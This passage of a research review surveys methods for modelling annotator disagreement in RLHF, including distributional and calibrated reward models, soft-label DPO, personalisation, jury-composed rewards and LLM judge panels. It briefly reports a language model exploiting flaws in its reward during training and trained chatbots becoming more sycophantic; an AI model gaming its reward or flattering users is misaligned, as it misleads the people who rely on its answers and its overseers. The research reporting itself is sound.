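A forced choice may also conceal annotators' clear views. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot responses to prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not instead of choosing a winner. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority.

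Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a single winner discards answers that most people support. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are reasonable, but training on only the more popular one would teach the chatbot to ignore the other.

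The 79% reflects how easily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure is therefore not evidence of distinct cultural perspectives, although participants' written reasons sometimes point to one. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model would give the runner-up a slightly lower score rather than discard it, and how often the chatbot still used that answer would depend on how strongly the developer optimised for high scores.

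The study's format is more useful than its headline number. A preference label is the same whether the annotator chose between two good answers or between a good answer and an offensive one. Some of the contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 may contain two responses that every annotator would have accepted, so giving everyone the majority's choice would do little harm. Others may include a response that a minority would find unacceptable. Developers could distinguish these cases by asking annotators whether each response is acceptable, as well as which is better.

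## What could annotator-level models add to preference training?

A developer who keeps each annotator's preference labels could find the pairs that divide people, train a chatbot to give more than one kind of answer, adapt answers to each user, or choose whose preferences count. Researchers have tried all of these, but many experiments test only the reward model, and a more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better chatbot. So far, researchers have shown gains in detecting contested pairs, and in using a set of models to reproduce a split among annotators, only for reward models. For soft labels, personalisation and statements written for a group, they have also trained language models and compared their outputs.

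### Detecting contested pairs

Since a Bradley-Terry model cannot tell divided annotators from indifferent ones, Zhang and colleagues trained a distributional reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ across annotators. The difference between the rewards for A and B then follows a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance:

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

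During training, the correlation ρ is higher for pairs that many annotators called a tie, since someone who finds two responses alike will reward them alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training minimises the KL divergence between these predicted shares and the annotators' actual labels. Two pairs with equal mean rewards can then look quite different:

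| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Strong preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

To flag contested pairs, the researchers looked for a small gap between the means combined with large standard deviations. On MultiPref, this detected strongly opposed preferences with an ROC AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on merged labels. On HelpSteer2, the ROC AUC rose from 0.482 to 0.582, and a model that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. The model that predicts means and standard deviations was also as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model at predicting which response annotators preferred (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref).

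A score of 0.615 is still low. A developer who removed every flagged pair from the training data would lose many pairs that people agree on and still leave many contested ones in. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs or treating them specially during RLHF, but they did not train a language model to test this.

The researchers used the detector to check WildBench, a benchmark that scores chatbots by having a language model judge their answers to real users' requests. They ranked its prompts by how divisive the answers were likely to be and read the top 50. In 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Another eight prompts were unclear. In six of these, a chatbot had asked the user what they meant, and it lost five times. A developer who wants a cautious chatbot could set such prompts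 aside so that the benchmark doesn't penalise it for a defensible policy. Even an inaccurate detector can be used this way, because a person can read the 50 prompts.

### Why comparisons do not reveal the variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a basic obstacle for models of this type. If each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and the rewards are independent, the chance that someone prefers A is:

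P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and two standard deviations of 1, the formula gives 76%. Multiplying all four numbers by ten gives the same result, so comparisons alone cannot show how large the spread is. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs for slight and strong preferences supply a unit of measurement, but many datasets record only which response the annotator preferred.

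Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two "anchor" labels per response, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances of passing the standards τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to those chances. Then:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose people's scores for a response are normally distributed, with 0 as the standard for acceptable and 1 as the standard for good. If 84% of people find the response acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 60% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4, because most people who don't think it's good think it's unacceptable.

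In their experiments, however, Fang and colleagues got the anchor labels from other models rather than people. A published reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each response, and the researchers converted the score into two yes-or-no labels. These labels contain no information about how people differ over a response. The estimated variance may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict from the text.

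The anchors did improve some results. With MultiPref as training data, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80.4% using labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy was slightly lower with the DeepSeek labels, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, and scored its responses with a separate, larger reward model. Rewards with anchors led to the highest scores. With a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels or a variance model without anchors, scores soon fell during training because the language model learned to exploit flaws in those rewards. When the researchers instead picked the best of several responses, lowering each response's reward in proportion to its standard deviation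 helped.

None of the competing models received the anchor labels, so the gain may come from the extra supervision by strong models rather than from modelling variance. The final score is also a single number from a single model, and it does not measure whether people with minority preferences were better served. Penalizing responses with a large spread could even hurt these people if others dislike the responses they need.

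### Soft labels in direct preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. Instead, the language model's own probabilities imply a reward gap h, which grows as training makes response A more likely relative to B. If p is the share of annotators who prefer A, three versions of the loss are:

ordinary DPO: −log σ(h)

conservative DPO: −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)

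geometric DPO: −log σ((2p − 1)h)

Ordinary DPO ignores p. The conservative version is the soft-label loss from earlier sections, with its minimum at σ(h) = p. The third comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). For a pair that splits 60–40, these losses push the model towards A with the following strength:

| Reward gap so far | Ordinary | Conservative | Geometric |
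|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.08 |

The conservative loss widens the gap between A and B until it reaches 0.41, where the model reproduces the 60–40 split, and narrows the gap if it grows larger. The geometric loss keeps widening the gap in A's favour with no stopping point, but it gives contested pairs less influence and evenly split pairs none.

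The geometric version produced better text. Google's PaLM 2-XS model, trained on plans for everyday tasks, beat GPT-4's plans 72% of the time with the geometric loss, 66% with the ordinary one and 36% with the conservative one. On requests for help from a chatbot, the figures were 20%, 16% and 16%. Yet the conservative version was best on average at predicting which response the rater preferred. The paper's explanation is that a model can closely match the distribution of preferences and still give a poor response the highest probability.

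These results come from trained language models, but they provide little evidence about human disagreement. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels, so p measures that model's confidence rather than a vote among annotators. The same model also judged which responses won. The researchers had each trained model always give its most likely response, so a model that had learned to answer one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time would get no credit for it.

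### A set of reward models that splits as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models and treating each as a voter. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, then three of five equally weighted models should favour A and two should favour B. A developer could fine-tune a separate language model on each reward model, then either show users several answers, let them pick a model, or choose one at random for each request.

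A small set of models can reproduce annotators' vote shares fairly accurately. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error in the vote share would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This is at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 models, so the set's share would typically be within ten percentage points of the true one. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in inverse proportion to the permitted squared error. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they train the models one after another. The first learns from the annotators' shares. If it favours A on a pair where annotators split 60–40 for A, the set's vote for A is 100%, which is 40 points too high, so the next model learns to lean towards B on that pair.

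On four datasets, two to four models fine-tuned from Llama 3 were enough to beat the best possible single reward model, and the gains levelled off at about six. The comparison is easy to win because it counts the single model as one vote, always for the majority's choice. On a 60–40 pair, that model's squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, while two models that disagree split 50–50 and have an error of 0.1² = 0.01. A single Bradley-Terry model could match the split exactly by predicting 60%. The case for several models rests on the next stage of training, in which a language model strongly optimized for one reward will give nearly everyone the response the majority prefers. Halpern and colleagues did not train the language models, but they had each reward model rank 100 responses to a prompt and found that the rankings differed.

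Their method needs several labels per pair but no annotator identifiers, so it can use more datasets. However, without identifiers, the models need not correspond to real people. Five simulated voters could match the shares for comments B and C in the running example even if none of them judged as annotators 4 and 5 do. With identifiers, a developer could train models for actual groups of people. *Learning from Personal Preferences*, by Jiang, Ustun and Hullman, proposes a set of models that each specialise in one segment of the population.

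### Serving the individual

To adapt to a new user, a reward model has to learn their preferences from a few examples. *Variational preference learning* does this with an encoder, a network that reads some of the user's preference pairs and produces a probability distribution over a vector z, which represents that user. The reward model then scores a response from both the text and z. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train both networks together to maximise:

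log P(the user's choices, given z) − β × KL(distribution of z for this user, standard distribution)

The second term keeps the distribution of z close to a shared starting point unless the user's choices justify moving it, much as partial pooling does for annotators with few labels.

Poddar and colleagues constructed two users for their main language experiment from a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. One always preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. After they removed the pairs of responses on which these users agreed, a single reward model for both was right 49.8% of the time, about as good as guessing, while the personalised model was right 74.8% of the time. With four such users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The experiment shows that the method can distinguish users who each follow a fixed rule, which is much easier than predicting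 real people's preferences. Poddar and colleagues trained complete systems only for simulated robots, which learned, for example, where a user wanted a bowl placed.

The encoder can also fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that the reward model sometimes learned to ignore z and scored responses the same way for every user. Kim and Kim tested for this by reversing all of a user's choices. If the encoder gives almost the same z for the reversed choices, it has learned nothing about the user. They then trained the encoder to produce opposite vectors for opposite choices, and they report that this improved predictions.

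Another approach gives everyone the same small set of reward functions but weights them differently for each user:

r_user(response) = w₁φ₁(response) + … + w_Kφ_K(response)

A model can represent each person's preferences as a weighted mix of shared reward functions, so it has to learn only a few weights per person. One function might reward brevity and another formality. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, estimate these weights along with their uncertainty, and let uncertain estimates count for less in training. They report higher accuracy than earlier personalised methods on three benchmarks, for both familiar and new users. One benchmark, PRISM, has 1,500 real participants with an average of only 5.7 conversations each.

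People's choices are hard to predict even with a good deal of pooled data. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences from 1,113 PRISM participants correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. Personalisation could correct some of the remaining errors, but not those caused by people's own inconsistency.

The most direct test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tried a trained language model with the people it was meant to serve. The researchers invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later. They had trained one version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on everyone's pooled preferences. For another version, they also trained a short set of vectors for each participant, which they placed before the prompt. Without knowing which was which, each participant talked to both of these, the off-the-shelf Llama, and a version whose instructions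 described the participant.

| Model | Chosen as best first response | Average rating compared with off-the-shelf Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Off-the-shelf | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The individual vectors added 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant difference. After a full conversation, the two trained models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

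Kirk and colleagues had only about 45 ratings per person. The ratings were all two years old, and most were for responses of under 50 words. More ratings, or more recent ones, might make personalisation more useful. The pooled model can also adapt somewhat to different people without knowing who they are, because they ask about different things.

Both trained models became more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated such responses higher even after the researchers controlled for response length. The study therefore measures what people liked in a conversation of a few minutes, and does not show whether a chatbot that follows each person's ratings more closely would serve them well over months.

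### Composing a panel

Some systems predict what each person in a group would prefer and combine the predictions to choose a text for the whole group. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked people for written opinions on political and moral questions. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted statements that the group might agree on. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much that person would like each draft, and the system combined these predictions to pick one.

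Which draft a system prefers depends on how it combines each annotator's predicted ratings. Suppose five people would rate one draft 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and another 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. A system that averages the ratings would choose the first draft (5 against 4.4), but one that protects the least satisfied person would choose the second, because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 1.

Participants preferred the system's statements more than 70% of the time over those of a language model that had only been given instructions, and more than 65% of the time over the best human-written opinion. The system also beat a trained version without the ranking step, which is good evidence that the individual predictions helped. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

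In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this design further with the Habermas Machine. It predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements, then combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head contests. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

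Like jury learning, both systems predict separate judgements and combine them by an explicit rule. But each member of the group has just written an opinion on the question, which is much better evidence than old ratings of other texts. Members also see the outcome and can reject it, and the developer doesn't choose the members. However, the systems write one statement for one group and do not train a general chatbot to follow a panel's preferences.

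A jury-composed reward would do that. Take the earlier Pell Grant example, with response A mentioning the grants and B leaving them out. Suppose 90% of the annotators come from richer families, and the model predicts that 40% of them would prefer A, compared with 95% of low-income students. The developer draws a jury of twelve and reserves four seats for low-income students. The share that prefers A becomes:

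(8 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.95) / 12 = 0.58

The developer can use this share as a soft label in training the reward model:

| Whose preferences count | Share that prefers A | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| Jury with four low-income students | 0.58 | +0.34 |
| Same jury, if the model predicts only half the difference between the groups | 0.52 | +0.08 |

The jury reverses the ranking of the responses. The last row assumes an error like the one Chen and Lee found for the most toxic comments. With that error, A would barely win with the same seats.

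Averaging predicted choices is safer than averaging reward scores. Poddar and colleagues note that comparisons don't fix the scale of each person's rewards, so a juror whose scores ran from 0 to 100 would outweigh one whose scores ran from 0 to 1. A composed reward also doesn't produce a chatbot whose answers vary, since strong optimisation would still make it answer A nearly every time.

The dataset for such a reward would need the stable identifiers, overlapping judgements and repeated questions that help other annotator-level models. The jury adds three requirements:

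- the traits or attitudes that define the seats, collected with consent
- enough people of each kind to fill the seats with different individuals in each draw

- a test set in which real panels with the chosen composition judge the pairs

PRISM has identifiers and detailed profiles, but participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same pair. MultiPref has four judgements per pair, which is too few to check a jury of twelve.

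### Testing and training for safety

Researchers already have large rater panels for safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released DICES in 2023, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses. In one part, 123 raters in the United States, deliberately chosen for their varied backgrounds, judged each of 350 conversations. With that many ratings, the standard error of the share who find a conversation unsafe is at most about 0.05, compared with up to 0.29 for three raters. A developer can also compare groups on the same conversation, and see whether half of one group finds a response unsafe when 20% of all raters do.

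Developers can test a safety classifier or a reward model directly on DICES, since both take existing conversations as input. A new chatbot writes responses that the DICES panel hasn't rated, so its developer would have to recruit another panel or rely on a model trained to predict the original panel's ratings.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how varied safety ratings affect language models in training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts related to gender, with about three raters per response. They used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' answers.

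In one experiment, they changed only how they handled disagreement:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal because keeping every rating reduces toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. But keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples as using one label per response, and raters agreed fully on only about 15% of responses, so the amount of data could account for some of the differences. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, because both start from the same ratings and give each response at most one label. Averaging did much better than majority voting and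 almost as well as keeping every rating. So the experiment is good evidence against majority voting on a five-point scale, where three raters may easily choose three different points, but weak evidence that a model needs the separate ratings.

Another experiment changed whose ratings the models learned from, with equal numbers from each group. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These effects were consistent across the seven models but smaller than the difference between averaging and majority voting.

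They also don't show that one group's ratings produce a better chatbot. Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups apparently apply different standards, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may be closer to one group's standards than the other's. Ali and colleagues had experts check those scores, and the experts agreed with 85% of them. To find out whether training on a group's ratings serves that group, they would have needed its members to rate the new answers.

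## Can language models replace a human panel?

Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of human raters to score their models' answers. Developers now often use a language model as a "judge" in this way, largely because it costs less than hiring annotators. Some use several models at once and call them a jury. They usually assume that each item has one right answer, and they take a vote so that the models' mistakes cancel out. In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues instead predict how particular people would judge a comment, so the verdict should change when different people are chosen.

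### Panels that look for one right answer

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For questions with a known answer, each model marked a response as correct or incorrect and the majority decided. On three such datasets, the panel's kappa with human annotators was between 0.76 and 0.91, compared with 0.63 to 0.84 for GPT-4. The panel cost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. Part of the gap in kappa came from GPT-4's instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its lowest kappa from 0.63 to 0.73.

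Verga and colleagues compare their method to pooling human judgements, which they say evens out people's errors and subjective biases. Pooling makes sense when the question is whether a response contains the known answer. On a question like "Is this comment toxic?", it would remove the differences that a perspectivist wants to keep.

A more elaborate panel, LLM Jury-on-Demand, changes its members for each item. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for each of ten judges to predict, from features such as a text's length and topic, whether that judge's score would be close to a human expert's. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. On one task, scoring whether an answer was supported by the documents it drew on, the system's scores had a rank correlation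 of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge.

Jury-on-Demand and jury learning both let the panel vary with the content. In jury learning, the developer chooses whose views matter, whereas Jury-on-Demand selects the judges expected to come closest to the expert's score. If experts disagreed, a judge that matched the minority would count as unreliable.

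### The arithmetic of correlated votes

Mistakes cancel out only if the judges make different ones. Suppose each judge is wrong on 30% of items. On 40% of items, all the judges give the same answer, right or wrong, and on the rest they answer independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.4.

| Judges | Majority wrong, if judges are independent | Majority wrong, with correlation of 0.4 | Effective votes, with correlation of 0.4 |
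|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 22% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 10% | 18% | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 12% | 2.5 |

Even an unlimited number of judges would be wrong 12% of the time (30% of 40%), because adding judges can't correct the mistakes they all share.

The last column comes from a formula for survey samples. If each vote has variance v and any two votes have correlation φ, the average of k votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives:

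effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of the item's 100 human labels. On the MNLI items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

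The panel was right on 72.0% of these items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Using models from different companies helped little. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. Errors were most correlated between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

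Studies of other tasks have found similar numbers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.4 independent ones on one dataset of preference pairs and 2.9 on another. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates an upper limit of about 2.0 effective votes on HelpSteer2 and 1.4 on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose reference labels came from GPT-4.

A panel with two effective votes can be more accurate than two judges, because the formula measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is right. In the table above, nine correlated judges are worth 2.1 votes but make fewer mistakes than three independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations for labelling shop products were worth 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them.

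Some of the readings counted as errors in Kohli's study were shared by many people. On 51 MNLI items, all nine models gave the same label, which differed from the majority's, but on average 35% of the human annotators had chosen it too. A perspectivist wouldn't count all of these as mistakes. The panel still failed to show that people were divided, because the models all gave the same label.

### How many people is a panel worth?

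A panel of models might still be useful to a perspectivist if it splits roughly as people do. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this by comparing the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did. They summed the squared differences and calculated how many randomly chosen people would give the same error on average.

If 60% of all potential annotators would call comment B from the running example toxic, the expected squared error from asking one person is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, and from asking m people it is 0.48/m. If every model in a panel labels the comment toxic, the error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. The panel therefore has the same expected error as 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 people, however many models it contains.

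The study's 32 models included newer ones than Kohli's, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. On the three parts of ChaosNLI, the panel was as informative about the spread of human labels as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li, Yu and Li estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures to no more than about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On 1,000 online comments with at least 50 human toxicity labels each, a different panel of 32 models was as informative as 1.5 people. Five human labels per item would therefore give a better picture of the spread than any of these panels.

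Choosing the models more carefully can help. On the MNLI items, the five most accurate models were worth 2.1 people. Replacing up to two of them with less accurate models that made different mistakes raised this to 2.5, more than all 32 models together. The 2.5 figure is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items.

### Asking one model how people would split

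Each model in these panels had to give a single label, even if it could predict that people would disagree. A developer can instead ask one model what percentage of annotators would call a comment toxic. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared this with asking a model ten times for the most likely human label and counting its answers. Asking for a percentage predicted disagreement better in more than 90% of comparisons, although counting answers predicted the majority label better.

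Their 60 setups combined these two methods with five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and three reasoning settings. Models trained with RLHF either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The others were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that rewards answers software can check, as in mathematics or programming. The tasks were to predict how people had judged hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses.

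Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement. On items where at least a third of annotators opposed the majority, the RLVR models did better than the RLHF models in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Step-by-step reasoning helped the RLHF models in about two-thirds of comparisons.

The evidence that RLVR itself does harm is weaker than this suggests. In all ten combinations of dataset and prompt, the RLVR models' average error on the contested items was higher than that of RLHF models reasoning step by step, but in five of them it was lower than that of RLHF models answering directly. Most of these reasoning models were also smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so they had not gone through its reinforcement learning.

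One possible explanation is that a model that has learned to look for one correct answer may also treat annotation guidelines as having only one correct application. In 85% of 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart gave different predictions, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the RLHF model accounted for how people's backgrounds might affect their answers.

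None of the three approaches did well on contested items, where average errors ranged from 19 to 29 percentage points. The minority's share on these items was always between a third and a half, so answering "50%" every time would never be off by more than 17 points. That method would be useless on ordinary items, but the comparison shows how one-sided the models' estimates were where people were divided.

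Small models trained on thousands of human labels often did better than prompted models. On randomly chosen hate-speech posts, the variance predicted by a fine-tuned DeBERTa model correlated at 0.55 with the variance of the human labels, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. On chatbot preferences, however, its correlation was only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted model.

### Examples and instructions to consider other views

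*Seeing All Sides* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts could do the same job for developers without that many labels. It used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: hate speech, offensive language and abuse in English, misogyny in Arabic, and irony in Italian. One prompt simply asked for a label. Another said that the task was subjective and asked the model to consider different perspectives. For the Brexit tweets, this prompt named the perspectives of Muslim immigrants and people from other backgrounds.

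On every dataset, the best prompt that asked for different perspectives predicted the spread of labels better than the best ordinary prompt. Adding one example per label had less consistent effects. Between the best setup without examples and the best with them, the error, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, fell from 0.25 to 0.13 on the Arabic tweets but rose from 0.14 to 0.18 on the offensive tweets. Asking for a single label worked best on the English datasets, and asking for probabilities worked best on the Arabic one.

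The strongest fine-tuned systems from the 2023 Learning with Disagreements competition still predicted the majority label better than prompting did. Their F1 score was 92.9 on the Brexit tweets, compared with 89.3 for prompting, and 83.2 on the Arabic tweets, compared with 44.1. Muscato and colleagues also report a cross-entropy of 0.25 on the offensive tweets, but the lowest possible score by the competition's measure is about 0.34, so their figure is probably not comparable with the competition's results.

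### Prompting with a demographic persona

Predicting the overall spread doesn't tell a developer who holds which view. A developer may instead describe a person or group and ask the model to answer as they would, without collecting anyone's past labels. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) calls this sociodemographic persona prompting. The method would make jury seats easy to fill because it needs no annotators.

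Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models. The models rated how intimate, offensive or polite a text was on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings from each group of annotators. The similarity score is 1 minus a quarter of the Wasserstein distance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

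When given no persona, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Among models that had only learned to predict text, the average score was 0.089 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators. That gap is equivalent to shifting about 36% of the probability by one point on the scale. Among models trained to follow instructions, the gap was 0.047.

On average, personas had little effect on the instruction-trained models, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Personas brought predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and moved them further from those of minority groups, particularly for offensiveness. Personas that combined two traits made this worse. The models without instruction training did not show this pattern, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that the training may be a source of the problem.

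One of their examples shows how a persona can exaggerate a difference. Four men and four women rated a profane comment criticising men who restrict women's rights. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, though only two of the four women had chosen that answer. Four people are too few to represent a group, but a jury filled with copies of this persona would treat women as nearly unanimous.

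These results agree with Lo and colleagues' finding that Llama's predictions were sometimes worse with demographic descriptions than with the text alone. A developer who fills a minority group's seats with personas could get less accurate predictions for that group than with no persona.

### Using people where models do worst

A mixed design uses a language model to rate every text and human ratings to correct the model's errors. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) use this design in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* to estimate each group's average rating over a collection of texts. They first collect human ratings at random and train a second model to predict, from an annotator's demographics, how far the language model's rating will be from the annotator's. They then collect more ratings from the groups with the largest predicted errors and update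 the predictions as new ratings come in.

In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is:

average model rating + average of [(human rating − model rating) / chance of collecting the human rating]

The second average covers all possible ratings from that group, and the term is zero where nobody was asked. Suppose the model's average is 2.0 and there are 100 possible ratings, each with a 20% chance of selection. If the researchers collect 20 of them and people rate the texts 0.5 points higher than the model on average, the correction is 20 × (0.5 / 0.2) / 100 = 0.5, and the estimate is 2.5. Because each difference is divided by its chance of selection, asking one group more often doesn't distort the result.

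Mehrotra and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 existing ratings per task and a budget of 200. These are the average errors of GPT-5.2 on offensiveness, in percentage points:

| Method | Age 50 and over | Average of three age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Model with a persona | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Model with human ratings collected at random | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Model with human ratings directed at its errors | 5.2 | 6.0 |

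Almost all of the improvement came from having some human ratings. Directing those ratings at the model's errors made little difference for people aged 50 and over, and it raised the average error across the age groups. On politeness, it helped the oldest group more (an error of 11.2 against 13.6), but the average error was again slightly worse. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the groups that models predict worst, not as a better choice overall.

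The groups with the largest predicted errors aren't always minorities. On offensiveness, the method collected an average of 6.8 ratings from Black annotators, compared with 9.0 under random sampling. It can also collect many ratings from a group whose members disagree with one another, because it doesn't separate that disagreement from the model's mistakes. A developer could set a minimum number of ratings for each group to avoid neglecting small ones.

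The corrected averages describe a whole collection of texts. A platform can use them to learn that its model overestimates how offensive older people find the comments on its site, but not to predict how those people would judge a particular comment. A jury verdict or a preference label requires that kind of prediction, so the platform would still have to ask people about individual items or train a model on their labels.

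## Why did mainstream RLHF mostly not adopt these methods?

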